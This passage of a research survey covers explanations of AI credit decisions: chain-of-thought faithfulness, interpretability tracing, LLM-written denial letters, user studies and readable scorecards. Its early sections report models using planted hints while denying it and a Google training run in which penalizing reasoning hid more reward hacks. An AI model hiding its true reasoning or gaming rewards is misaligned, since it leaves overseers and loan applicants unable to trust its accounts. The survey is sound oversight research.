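The paper counted mentions by keyword search. A chain of thought in which the model quotes the hint and then claims to ignore it would count as a mention, so the top row probably overstates how often the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. Even by this generous count, the final answers omitted the hint about two thirds of the time.

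Asking the model directly may not help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that plants a reason in a model's chain of thought. If Einstein would be an expected answer, for example, the planted reason might be that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, so the answer should avoid him. The planted reasons affected the answers, but the models didn't disclose this. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote, "I don't see any hints in this question".

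### When written reasoning is informative

Hint tests may understate how faithful a model's stated reasoning is, because a hint lets the model reach an answer without working it out. On harder problems, the model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers test whether it does by altering the written reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and relates the result to task difficulty.

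If inserting an error into a language model's written reasoning changes its answer, the answer depended on that reasoning. The reasoning is then informative, though it can still be incomplete. Many credit decisions may be easy, however. The loan model only requires adding up the points and comparing the total with 6, so a capable language model might reach the same decision whatever it wrote first.

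*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the written steps are false, since a chain of thought can list steps that really contributed and still leave out another influence. But an incomplete explanation is a serious problem in a denial letter, because US law doesn't let a creditor leave out a principal reason.

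Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to someone watching for particular problems. Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor looking for harmful influences would have caught most of them, but an applicant also needs to know about ordinary influences.

Training can improve self-reports. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as homes, vacations and loans, using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The prompts never stated the weights, but the models could report them fairly accurately when asked. Further training on correct reports made the models' reports more accurate, including those about decisions this training hadn't covered.

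This is good evidence that a language model's account of itself can do more than repeat what people usually write, since random weights don't appear in anyone's explanations. But the researchers knew which reports were correct because they had chosen the weights. A lender would first have to measure what its model responds to, which brings back the problems of attribution methods. The reports also concerned weights that applied across many decisions, while a rejected applicant asks about a single decision.

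### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

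In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned most hacks in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

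A well-meaning lender could train a model not to mention an applicant's neighborhood in its reasoning. The model might stop mentioning the neighborhood while the neighborhood still influenced its decisions, and the lender would have lost the easiest way to notice that influence.

Future models may also do less of their reasoning in writing, which would make their chains of thought an incomplete record of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to work partly outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

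### Tracing an addition problem

Researchers can try to trace the computation inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the network out of units that each respond to a recognizable pattern, such as "a number near 36" or "a number ending in 6". They mapped which units influenced which others on a given prompt. To check the map, they suppressed or boosted patterns in the original network and observed whether the output changed as predicted.

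Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

Both methods give 95, so the false explanation does no harm here, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person using the school method might forget to carry the 1. The model's two paths would instead give a wrong answer if the rough estimate were too far off. If the rough path gave 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

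This kind of tracing can show that a particular internal step contributed to a single decision, and it can contradict the model's own account. Researchers could use it to look for an internal estimate of ethnicity in a credit model. But failing to find one wouldn't prove that the model had none, because the copy captures only part of the original computation. The Anthropic team reported that its maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that understanding a map could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The map of one addition problem also doesn't establish how the model adds other numbers, or whether its explanations of other kinds of decision are wrong.

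### Language models that assess loans

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested language models' explanations of their own loan predictions. They gave four small open-weight models the details of loan applications and asked for the probability that each borrower would repay. They calculated SHAP values for 250 loans and used them to classify the effect of each of 12 numerical features as positive, negative or neutral. Separately, they asked each model to classify the features' effects in the same way.

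The models' answers matched the SHAP values for 25% to 67% of the features, when guessing would be right for 33%. Also asking for a short rationale raised the match for two of the models, lowered it for one and left the best one unchanged at 8 of 12 features. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers came from associations with the features' names, not from how the model used the features. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, also found that self-explanations often did not match SHAP values on LendingClub loans.

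These results are a warning, but they provide little evidence about the best current models or about explanations for individual applicants. The four models were weak at the task. The prompts gave only each feature's name, without an application, so the answers were about lending in general. The SHAP values came from only four random orders of the features per loan, so they have considerable sampling error.

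### Putting another model's reasons into words

A lender can avoid self-explanation by keeping its credit model and using the language model only to write the letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LendingClub data with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two credit models trained for the study, a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees. When the prompt included the ranked attributions, the language models reproduced the ranking almost perfectly. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, which changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

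That test required only a list of feature names, so it doesn't show that a letter in full sentences would state the direction of each effect correctly or avoid adding causes that the attributions don't support.

The language models did much worse when they had to work out the top four features themselves from the application, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid. The table shows what share of the credit model's top four they named on average. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give 17%.

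| Credit model | No examples | Two worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 6% to 20% | 18% to 52% |
| Ensemble of trees | 10% to 23% | 20% to 38% |

Even perfect reasoning couldn't have solved this task reliably, because two credit models can give the same applicant the same risk for different reasons. The applicant's score of 9.5 in the loan model doesn't show that card use counts only when the credit history is short. The language models could offer only general knowledge about credit, and a letter based on that would sound sensible but describe some other lender's model.

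A language model that puts attributions into words can also make claims that the attributions don't support. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which a system tells a rejected applicant that a credit score of 580 contributed −0.35 to the decision and an income of $28,000 contributed −0.25. The applicant then asks what would happen with a higher income. The system replies that the income's SHAP value would probably become less negative, which could improve the evaluation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the attributions can't support that answer. The lender could answer the question properly by raising the income in the file and running the credit model again.

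### True reasons that don't help

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models, including current ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, on denials by systems with explicit rules for food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. A program could work out exactly which facts forced each denial, so the study did not need SHAP or any other approximate standard.

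In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, with the rules in its prompt, explained that the assets were over the limit. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

The same thing can happen in the loan model with the 2.75 cutoff from the earlier example. A letter that cites only the delinquency gives a true and sufficient reason, but removing the delinquency leaves a score of 6.5, which is still a rejection. At the original cutoff of 6, a letter that cites a complete set of sufficient reasons avoids this problem, because every such set includes card use, and lowering card use leads to approval.

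Arunkumar V counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. For denials with several reasons, 92% to 99% of explanations from the strongest commercial models passed this test, compared with 23% to 70% from the smallest open models. When a denial had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

Checking whether the cited reasons were correct didn't identify the useless explanations. Among explanations that covered one reason completely, 37% still left the person with no way to reverse the denial. Language models acting as judges also failed to identify the useless explanations when asked about correctness, and gave at least 84% of explanations 4 or 5 points out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished useful explanations from useless ones almost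 perfectly.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the denial, helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models tested. Even for Gemma-4-31B, a strong open model, removing access to the rules lowered the rate from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages don't show how often real applicants get useless explanations. The test is also lenient, because an explanation can pass without stating the change that would work. When the three small models had to propose specific changes, making exactly those changes reversed the denial only 17% to 21% of the time.

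A lender with a neural network has no list of rules to put in the prompt, but it can search for a counterfactual and ask a language model to describe it. However, when Arunkumar V gave the three small models the smallest change that would lead to approval, the advice they wrote worked in only 30% to 69% of cases. The lender could catch such failures by applying the changes in each draft letter to the application and rerunning its credit model before sending the letter.

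## What explanations do for applicants, and tools for exploring a decision beforehand

A faithful explanation helps applicants only if they can use it, for example to predict how the lender would treat a changed application, notice an error in their file or find a way to get approved. Researchers can test these abilities by giving people tasks. Many studies also ask people whether they understand or trust the system, but their answers don't always match how well they do on the tasks.

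Hardly any of this research involves rejected applicants. In most studies, the participants are volunteers playing the lender or professionals who use a model's advice at work. The results may not apply to applicants, because a lender has to judge whether the model is right about someone else, while an applicant already knows the decision and wants to contest or change it.

### What applicants ask for

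For *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people familiar with online services that decide on credit cards or insurance. Eight said they would keep changing their entries to get a better decision and to work out how the system behaved. Eight wondered why a friend had received a different decision, a contrastive question of the kind Miller's survey describes. Six had needed to contact a human agent because the automated service didn't make specific rules available. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these responses are, but they suggest that some people already do by trial and error what a counterfactual search does automatically.

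There is little experimental evidence on which explanations meet these needs. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, call user experiments on different types of post hoc explanation "largely nonexistent". They report that users benefit from interval-based counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. For example, a lender might tell an applicant to bring card use below 30% of the limit, instead of naming only 12%, one value that would have led to approval. The applicant would then know how much of the balance they could leave unpaid.

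The systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often treat the presentation of explanations as secondary. It also cites several studies which found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes an explanation good.

### Volunteers who play the lender

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports the largest of the loan experiments covered here, with 288 participants recruited online, most of whom had little experience with loan approvals. After eight practice cases with feedback, each participant approved or rejected eight loan requests and earned a 12p bonus for every correct decision.

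One group saw only the application. A second group also saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP values, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The AI was right on 83% of its test data, but Cau and Spano chose the eight loans so that it was wrong on three.

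Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP values would produce the most accurate decisions, but the results didn't support this. The SHAP group's improvement had a p-value of 0.035, above the planned threshold of 0.01, which was strict because the study tested several hypotheses. The p-value for counterfactuals was 0.015, also above the threshold.

Counterfactuals did improve accuracy in a further analysis that separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. They multiplied the estimated odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. This suggests that they mainly helped people reject bad advice, but the analysis was exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

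Participants rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP values. A lender that chose the format its customers found clearest might therefore reject the more useful one.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that participants followed the AI were about 3.4 times as large as when it was low. But among these eight loans, the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones.

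Cau and Spano also measured "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying demanding mental work. Among people who saw explanations, those who scored high were no more accurate than the others and found the task no easier.

An earlier study, Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*, tested whether people could predict a model's behavior after studying explanations of it. Chromik asked 16 people with graduate degrees to imagine lending their own money on a crowd-lending site. They spent 10 to 15 minutes with an interface that colored each entry in a table of loan requests by its SHAP value, summarized the values across many loans and gave short explanations in words. They then predicted the model's output for six requests.

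Six participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven believed they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of them beat random guessing. Some participants struggled with interactions between features. One described "very random correlations between different aspects". The model had only seven features, and Chromik had left out requests with more than two unusual SHAP values, so a real credit model would probably be harder to predict. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

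Some of these mistakes may come from the format rather than the reader. In the small loan model, card use has a Shapley value of 2. Someone who took that number at face value would expect the applicant to still be denied with lower card use, but lowering it would lead to approval.

### Professionals who use a model's advice

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarizes two projects by Chen and Talwalkar's research group. In the first, fraud analysts at the company Feedzai reviewed past online purchases that the researchers knew to be either fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts saw either the model's score alone or the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

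This was a strong test because it used real analysts and real transactions. The researchers also simulated the analyst with a machine-learning model, which they trained on the information analysts see, including the explanation, and tested on how well it identified fraud. The simulation supported the negative result, which suggests that the explanations contained little useful information beyond the score and transaction details, and that better charts wouldn't fix this.

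The second project concerned how organizers of scientific conferences match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. The researchers used a simpler substitute task, in which participants chose the article that best matched a short summary. Some participants saw highlights from standard explanation methods. Most of them found the highlights helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores.

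In one example, a phrase about rising river levels distinguished the correct article from the others, but the standard methods didn't visibly highlight it. The highlights may therefore have distracted people from the evidence that mattered. The researchers' own method, which highlighted passages that resembled the summary, led to better decisions than the scores alone or the standard explanations. It gives people information about the task and doesn't explain the model.

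### When explanations persuade and when they expose errors

The matching experiment shows that an explanation can make people both more confident and less accurate. Cau and Spano cite an income-prediction task in which feature-based explanations tended to make people follow the AI more often when it was wrong. They also cite a stock-trading study in which people were more likely to follow a confident but mistaken prediction if the explanation consisted of similar examples than if it listed features or gave a rule.

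The people in these experiments were all deciding whether to take a model's advice. A convincing but irrelevant explanation could plausibly mislead applicants similarly, by leading them to accept a denial they should have challenged, but these experiments didn't measure that risk.

Explanations can also reveal that a model is bad. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2024) describe an experiment by LIME's creators with a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

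The explanations worked because the participants already knew that snow isn't part of a wolf. Fraud analysts can't tell as easily whether a feature that raised the score was misleading in a particular case. Applicants know whether they have a credit card, so an explanation can help them find a false entry, but they usually can't tell whether five recent inquiries are a good reason to expect a default.

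### Shneiderman's alternative

Shneiderman's proposal starts from the poor record of explanations given after a decision. On Experiencing Data, he said he had seen few success stories and had searched a long time before finding one good user interface for post hoc explanations. He added that even the 11-project explainable AI program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, had not properly addressed what users would see.

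Shneiderman would rather prevent the confusion that makes people ask for an explanation. People would go through a process in steps, see what happened at each one, and go back to change things, instead of submitting a form and waiting for a verdict. His examples are Amazon's checkout and TurboTax, which guides people through their tax returns. In a 2021 essay, he describes visual control panels that show users their progress as "a still better approach" than explaining decisions. He wants developers to make explanations part of the design from the start rather than add them later.

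Shneiderman applies this to mortgages in his lecture slides. He first shows a post hoc report on a loan decision, then a "prospective user interface" where people can vary their income, the size of the loan or the deposit and see the predicted result before they apply. The stated goal is to "prevent confusion and surprise".

In the small loan model, someone with a short credit history, a recent delinquency and many inquiries, but low card use, has a score of 5.5 and would get the loan. If they are thinking of putting new furniture on their credit card before they apply, they can switch the card-use entry to "high" in the tool. The score rises to 9.5 and the tool shows a denial, so they can postpone the purchase. A counterfactual explanation would give them the same information only after they had bought the furniture and been denied the loan.

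Similar tools exist for other purposes. Microsoft's *NerdWallet* page, part of a collection of design examples, shows a 2020 calculator that compares renting with buying a house and lets users change the house price, interest rate, number of years and other figures. The Next Web (2022) mentions an example from Shneiderman's book of sliders for choosing music.

These examples are easier cases than a mortgage decision. A rent-or-buy calculator can use ordinary arithmetic, and tax software follows published rules. A lender's model consists of patterns learned from past loans, and the lender may want to keep it secret. So the examples show that people can use such interfaces, but not that the interfaces would work for credit decisions.

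### The Outcome-Explorer experiment

Hoque and Mueller's Outcome-Explorer goes further than a set of sliders by also showing how the inputs affect each other. It draws a causal model as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Each input has a knob, and when a user turns one, the tool updates everything that depends on that input, including the outcome.

In their housing example, access to highways affects both industrialization and property tax, and property tax affects house prices. If the user fixes the property tax, the tool fades the arrows leading into it, because highway access no longer affects it. The outcome is a weighted sum of the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Like the causal method of Karimi and colleagues, a mortgage version could raise savings automatically when the user enters a higher salary. Users could also fix their savings at the current amount.

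Hoque and Mueller tested a simplified version on 18 volunteers aged 19 to 35 with no expertise in machine learning. The tasks concerned house prices and diabetes, not loans. In one task, participants started with a house worth $35,000 (the dataset is old) and had to lower the price to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. Everyone used both the causal diagram and an alternative with input boxes and two SHAP charts. The same causal model made the predictions in both.

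| Average per participant | SHAP charts | Causal diagram | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to inputs that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 5.08 | 5.96 | Yes |
| Willingness to use it (out of 7) | 5.16 | 6.33 | Yes |

With the diagram, people made 47% fewer useless changes, but they did not reach the target significantly faster or with significantly fewer changes overall. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves about seven changes to relevant inputs with either tool. Trust didn't differ either, which Hoque and Mueller think may reflect participants' past bad experiences with automated systems.

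The main measure favored the diagram, because its faded or missing arrows show directly which inputs have no effect. The SHAP charts also gave those inputs an importance of zero, but participants kept changing them. Some reasonably suspected that an input might matter later or have an indirect effect. In the small loan model, for example, someone with high card use and a long credit history gets a Shapley value of zero for card use when compared with an applicant who has no adverse features. If the first person's history were short, the same card use would add 4 points.

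The experiment is only indirectly relevant to Shneiderman's proposal, because it compared two displays that both let participants try out changes. It did not compare exploration before a decision with an explanation after it. To test his idea, researchers would have to give one group of applicants an exploratory tool and another group an ordinary denial letter, then compare how many were surprised, how many found errors and how many eventually got a loan they could repay.

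### Whether the model responds sensibly

A tool for exploring decisions exposes any quirks in the model behind it. Ustun and colleagues' software once listed an additional late payment among the changes that would help a young applicant. Anyone using an exploratory tool could find a quirk like this by moving a slider, and it would cause the kind of confusion the tool is supposed to prevent.

The lender can respond by constraining its model, as the Wells Fargo researchers did, so that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. It would also have a new reason to, since customers would notice the quirks. But the constraint doesn't help when people enter unrealistic combinations of values, for which the model has no relevant training data.

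The full version of Outcome-Explorer has a "realism meter" to judge whether a user's entries are realistic. It sorts the training data into groups and calculates the probability that the entries belong to one of them. This seems a poor measure, because entries can fit one group better than the others without fitting any of them well. With only one group, the probability would be 1 for every combination of entries, however strange. Measuring the distance to the nearest real applications would be safer. The experiment with 18 volunteers didn't include the meter, so it provides no evidence that the meter helps.

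Exploration can also miss a solution. Suppose the lender in the small loan model lowered its cutoff to 5. None of the four possible changes would then lead to approval on its own, but five of the six pairs would. Someone who tried one control at a time, resetting each before moving the next, might wrongly conclude that nothing would help. With 20 features, there would be 190 pairs to try. Hoque and Mueller limited their system to about seven variables and acknowledge that real decisions can involve hundreds. A lender could reduce the problem by having software search for counterfactuals and offer them as starting points.

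The tool can lead to an unexpected denial if the applicant's entries differ from the lender's data. Suppose the credit file wrongly records high card use. The applicant enters "low", sees a score of 5.5 and expects approval, but the lender uses the file, calculates a score of 9.5 and denies the loan. The tool should therefore start with the data the lender will use. The applicant could then spot the error before applying, which would be much more useful than a denial letter that lists only the delinquency and the inquiries.

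### Behavior without reasons

Hoque and Mueller object that many interactive tools show the "if" but not the "why". A user can learn that a loan of $280,000 would be approved and one of $300,000 would not, without learning how the model reached either result or whether the difference is justified.

For an applicant who wants to know what to change, this objection isn't very strong. As with a counterfactual, every result comes from the model itself, and trying a change avoids the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP values. Exploration can also reveal interactions. An applicant who switches card use on and off, with a short history and then with a long one, will see that the two factors affect the decision only in combination.

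The objection is stronger for someone who wants to challenge the decision. They need a reason they can dispute, and a slider doesn't give one. Outcome-Explorer's diagram partly meets this need by showing the steps between inputs and outcome, but the tool makes its predictions with a readable causal model, so a lender can't simply attach the diagram to its neural network. The machine-learning practitioners who tried the tool also wanted it to include warnings, because a causal relationship that holds in one setting may not hold in another.

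### Gaming and copying

Lenders may worry that an exploratory tool would teach people to manipulate their applications. Claiming a higher income achieves nothing if the lender checks payslips. The risk comes from features that people can change without becoming more likely to repay, such as a card balance paid off with borrowed money. Counterfactual explanations create the same risk, but a tool open to everyone would spread the knowledge faster. A lender could leave such features out of the tool, though the tool's predictions would be less accurate. The lender would do better to stop using those features in the model.

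Competitors could also use the tool to copy the model. If it displayed scores, 16 queries would reveal everything about the small loan model. For a model with four yes/no features and no interactions, five would be enough. The lender could show only "approved" or "denied" and limit the number of attempts, but this would make it harder for honest users to see whether they were getting closer to approval. This conflict can't be avoided completely, but an adviser at the bank could ease it by exploring the options with the customer, which is one of the uses Hoque and Mueller suggest.

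### People who have already been refused

A tool for exploring a decision before applying comes too late for an applicant whose mortgage the lender has just rejected. The applicant can use its sliders to prepare for the next application, but not to challenge the rejection. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale argue that people should have "meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions" when a score has put them in the wrong category.

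In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman says that explainable AI should let people seek redress for decisions they consider unfair or incorrect. He also recommends that systems keep logs, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can review failures.

The same interface could help after a denial if the lender opened it with the rejected application filled in. The applicant could check every entry and see that correcting the one for card use would reverse the decision. The lender would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, because a retrained one might produce a different decision.

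In the US, a lender that offers an exploratory tool might still have to explain a negative result, even before a formal application. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, a creditor that evaluates someone's information in response to a prequalification request and tells them it would not approve a loan has denied an application and must send an adverse action notice. A tool that only tests invented figures may fall outside this rule, but one that uses a customer's real file and returns "denied" could trigger the same duty to give reasons as an ordinary rejection.

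## Why post hoc explanation is the default for deep networks, and the case for readable models

Early AI systems could explain their decisions without a separate procedure. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, answered "why" questions by displaying the rules it had applied. Readable models are even older in credit scoring. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces them to 1941, when Durand applied a statistical formula to instalment loans.

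Deep networks have no such rules to display. Three events in 2016 shaped the response: LIME and Grad-CAM appeared, DARPA announced its explainable AI program, and the EU adopted the GDPR. Afroogh and colleagues argue that DARPA's program brought post hoc methods into the mainstream and made readable designs an afterthought, and that the GDPR turned explanation into a compliance task. LIME appeared before DARPA's research teams started work in 2017, so the post hoc approach didn't originate with the program.

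Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which offered only shallow explanations. The most helpful kind, which let users interact with the system and adapt it, was the least used.

### Why the default took hold

One cause is that a network's learned features have no names. The hidden unit in the small loan network is an exception. It has only two inputs, so a person can call it "short history and high card use". Some lenders limit how many inputs can feed one learned feature to keep their models explainable, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase, Fifth Third Bank and Synchrony. This suggests that larger combinations are hard to interpret even for the people who trained the network.

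Post hoc methods also work on a finished model, so a tool such as SHAP does not change its predictions. Constraining a model's design can change its accuracy. Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small, sparse models took significantly longer to train.

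Free software made post hoc explanation even easier, since anyone can download the SHAP library and apply it to an existing model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those using AI used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. The most popular were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). The survey does not show how much of this popularity is due to free software. Its figures may be out of date, since Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) mentions a new survey planned for 2026.

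Secrecy is another reason for relying on post hoc explanation. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey, up from 17% in 2022. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, largely because some models came from suppliers. Customers who can't see inside a model can still run LIME or Kernel SHAP on it if the supplier lets them query it. But secrecy is a different problem from complexity, because a ten-line scorecard is as much a black box to the customer as a deep network if the supplier hides it.

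Finally, the duty to explain arises only after a decision. US law requires reasons for a denial but doesn't prescribe a type of model, so a lender can choose its model first and think about explanations later. This seems the weakest of the five causes, at least for banks. Under FinRegLab's framework, lenders choose the explanation method and the reference group while developing the model, and test sample letters before using the model.

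### Which models lenders use

Many credit decisions don't involve a deep network. FinRegLab gives no market shares, but it describes logistic regression as widely used and gradient-boosted trees as one of the most popular machine-learning techniques for credit. Some lenders use neural networks, especially with large and varied datasets. Banks don't widely use generative AI to approve or price loans. In the Bank of England's survey, gradient boosting made up 32% of AI uses, but the survey also covered insurers, investment firms and tasks such as fraud detection.

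Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. A person can follow one small tree but not the sum of thousands, so lenders often explain these models post hoc, as they would a network. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit-scoring researchers increasingly combine tree ensembles with SHAP.

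Most lenders combine post hoc tools with limits on the model. They may restrict the depth of its decision trees, or require that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. Banks tend to prefer models with fewer features, while other lenders are more likely to use thousands.

### Rudin's argument

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. Suppose a lender explains its black box with a simpler model. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead. If it agreed for only, say, 90% of applicants, the explanation would be wrong for the other 10%, and a denied applicant couldn't tell which group they were in.

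The small loan model shows both cases. With equal weight on all 16 possible applications, LIME's formula is

2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q − 1

With the cutoff of 6, this formula gives the wrong decision for 4 of the 16 applications. It correctly denies the applicant with all four adverse features. But if that applicant pays down their card, the formula gives 6.5 and still denies the loan, while the real model gives 5.5 and approves it.

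Another simple formula does better:

3·H + 3·U + D + Q

With the same cutoff, this scorecard makes the right decision on all 16 applications. By Rudin's reasoning, a lender that needs only a yes or no could replace the original model with the scorecard. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates couldn't, because the scorecard ranks some applicants in the wrong order. It gives 3 points to someone whose only adverse feature is a short history and 1 point to someone whose only adverse feature is a delinquency. The original model gives them 0 and 3.

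Lenders have largely accepted Rudin's argument about explanations that use a second model to approximate the first. FinRegLab reports that some companies used to explain a machine-learning model by fitting a linear "proxy" model to its outputs. The industry now widely recognizes that such proxies are too inaccurate, and FinRegLab says lenders shouldn't use them for denial letters.

Rudin's argument is weaker against a narrow claim about one decision, such as "With low card use, you would have been approved", because that claim doesn't stand in for the whole model. Zest AI, which sells credit models, defends Shapley values in a similar way in its white paper *Model Explainability* (2025), arguing that they come from the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

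That is correct for exact Shapley values with a stated reference, but they still leave out most of the model. Consider a lender with a different formula:

2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

The denied applicant again scores 9.5, and the Shapley values, measured against someone with no adverse features, are the same as in the original model. But lowering the card use in this model brings the score only to 7.5, which is still a denial. The same explanation is accurate for both models, even though the applicant would need opposite advice under the two models.

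A better argument for readable models is that other people can check what a lender says about a single decision. An auditor who can read the formula can test any claim about card use by hand, including claims the lender would prefer not to make. Applicants benefit less directly, because a lender may keep even a simple scorecard secret.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a 2018 competition organized by FICO, Google and several universities. Entrants received data on home-equity credit lines and had to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. In a 2019 article about the competition, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin reported that deep networks and simpler models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the error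 expected from random sampling. The Capital One researchers' network had also been no more accurate than a logistic regression on FICO's data.

Larger comparisons usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (50% for guessing). A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* uses as its baseline, found that ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 points. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes their usual lead over logistic regression as "material but not overwhelming". In its own tests on credit risk, two kinds of tree ensemble beat every neural network, possibly because trees split the data at thresholds, which suits features such as debt ratios.

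However, logistic regression is not the most accurate readable model. An additive model replaces its fixed weights with curves:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f with one input is a curve that a person can plot, and each f with two inputs is a table. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version that builds these curves and tables from many small trees. It could represent the loan model exactly, with a table for history and card use that has 4 in one cell and 0 in the other three.

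*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested an EBM alongside the strongest methods for tabular data. The benchmark includes four public datasets about borrowers. The table shows each method's AUC, in percent, after tuning the method and combining its best versions. XGBoost is a gradient-boosting program, and TabM is a neural network.

| Dataset | Borrowers | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | TabM |
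| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home-equity credit lines (FICO) | 10,459 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
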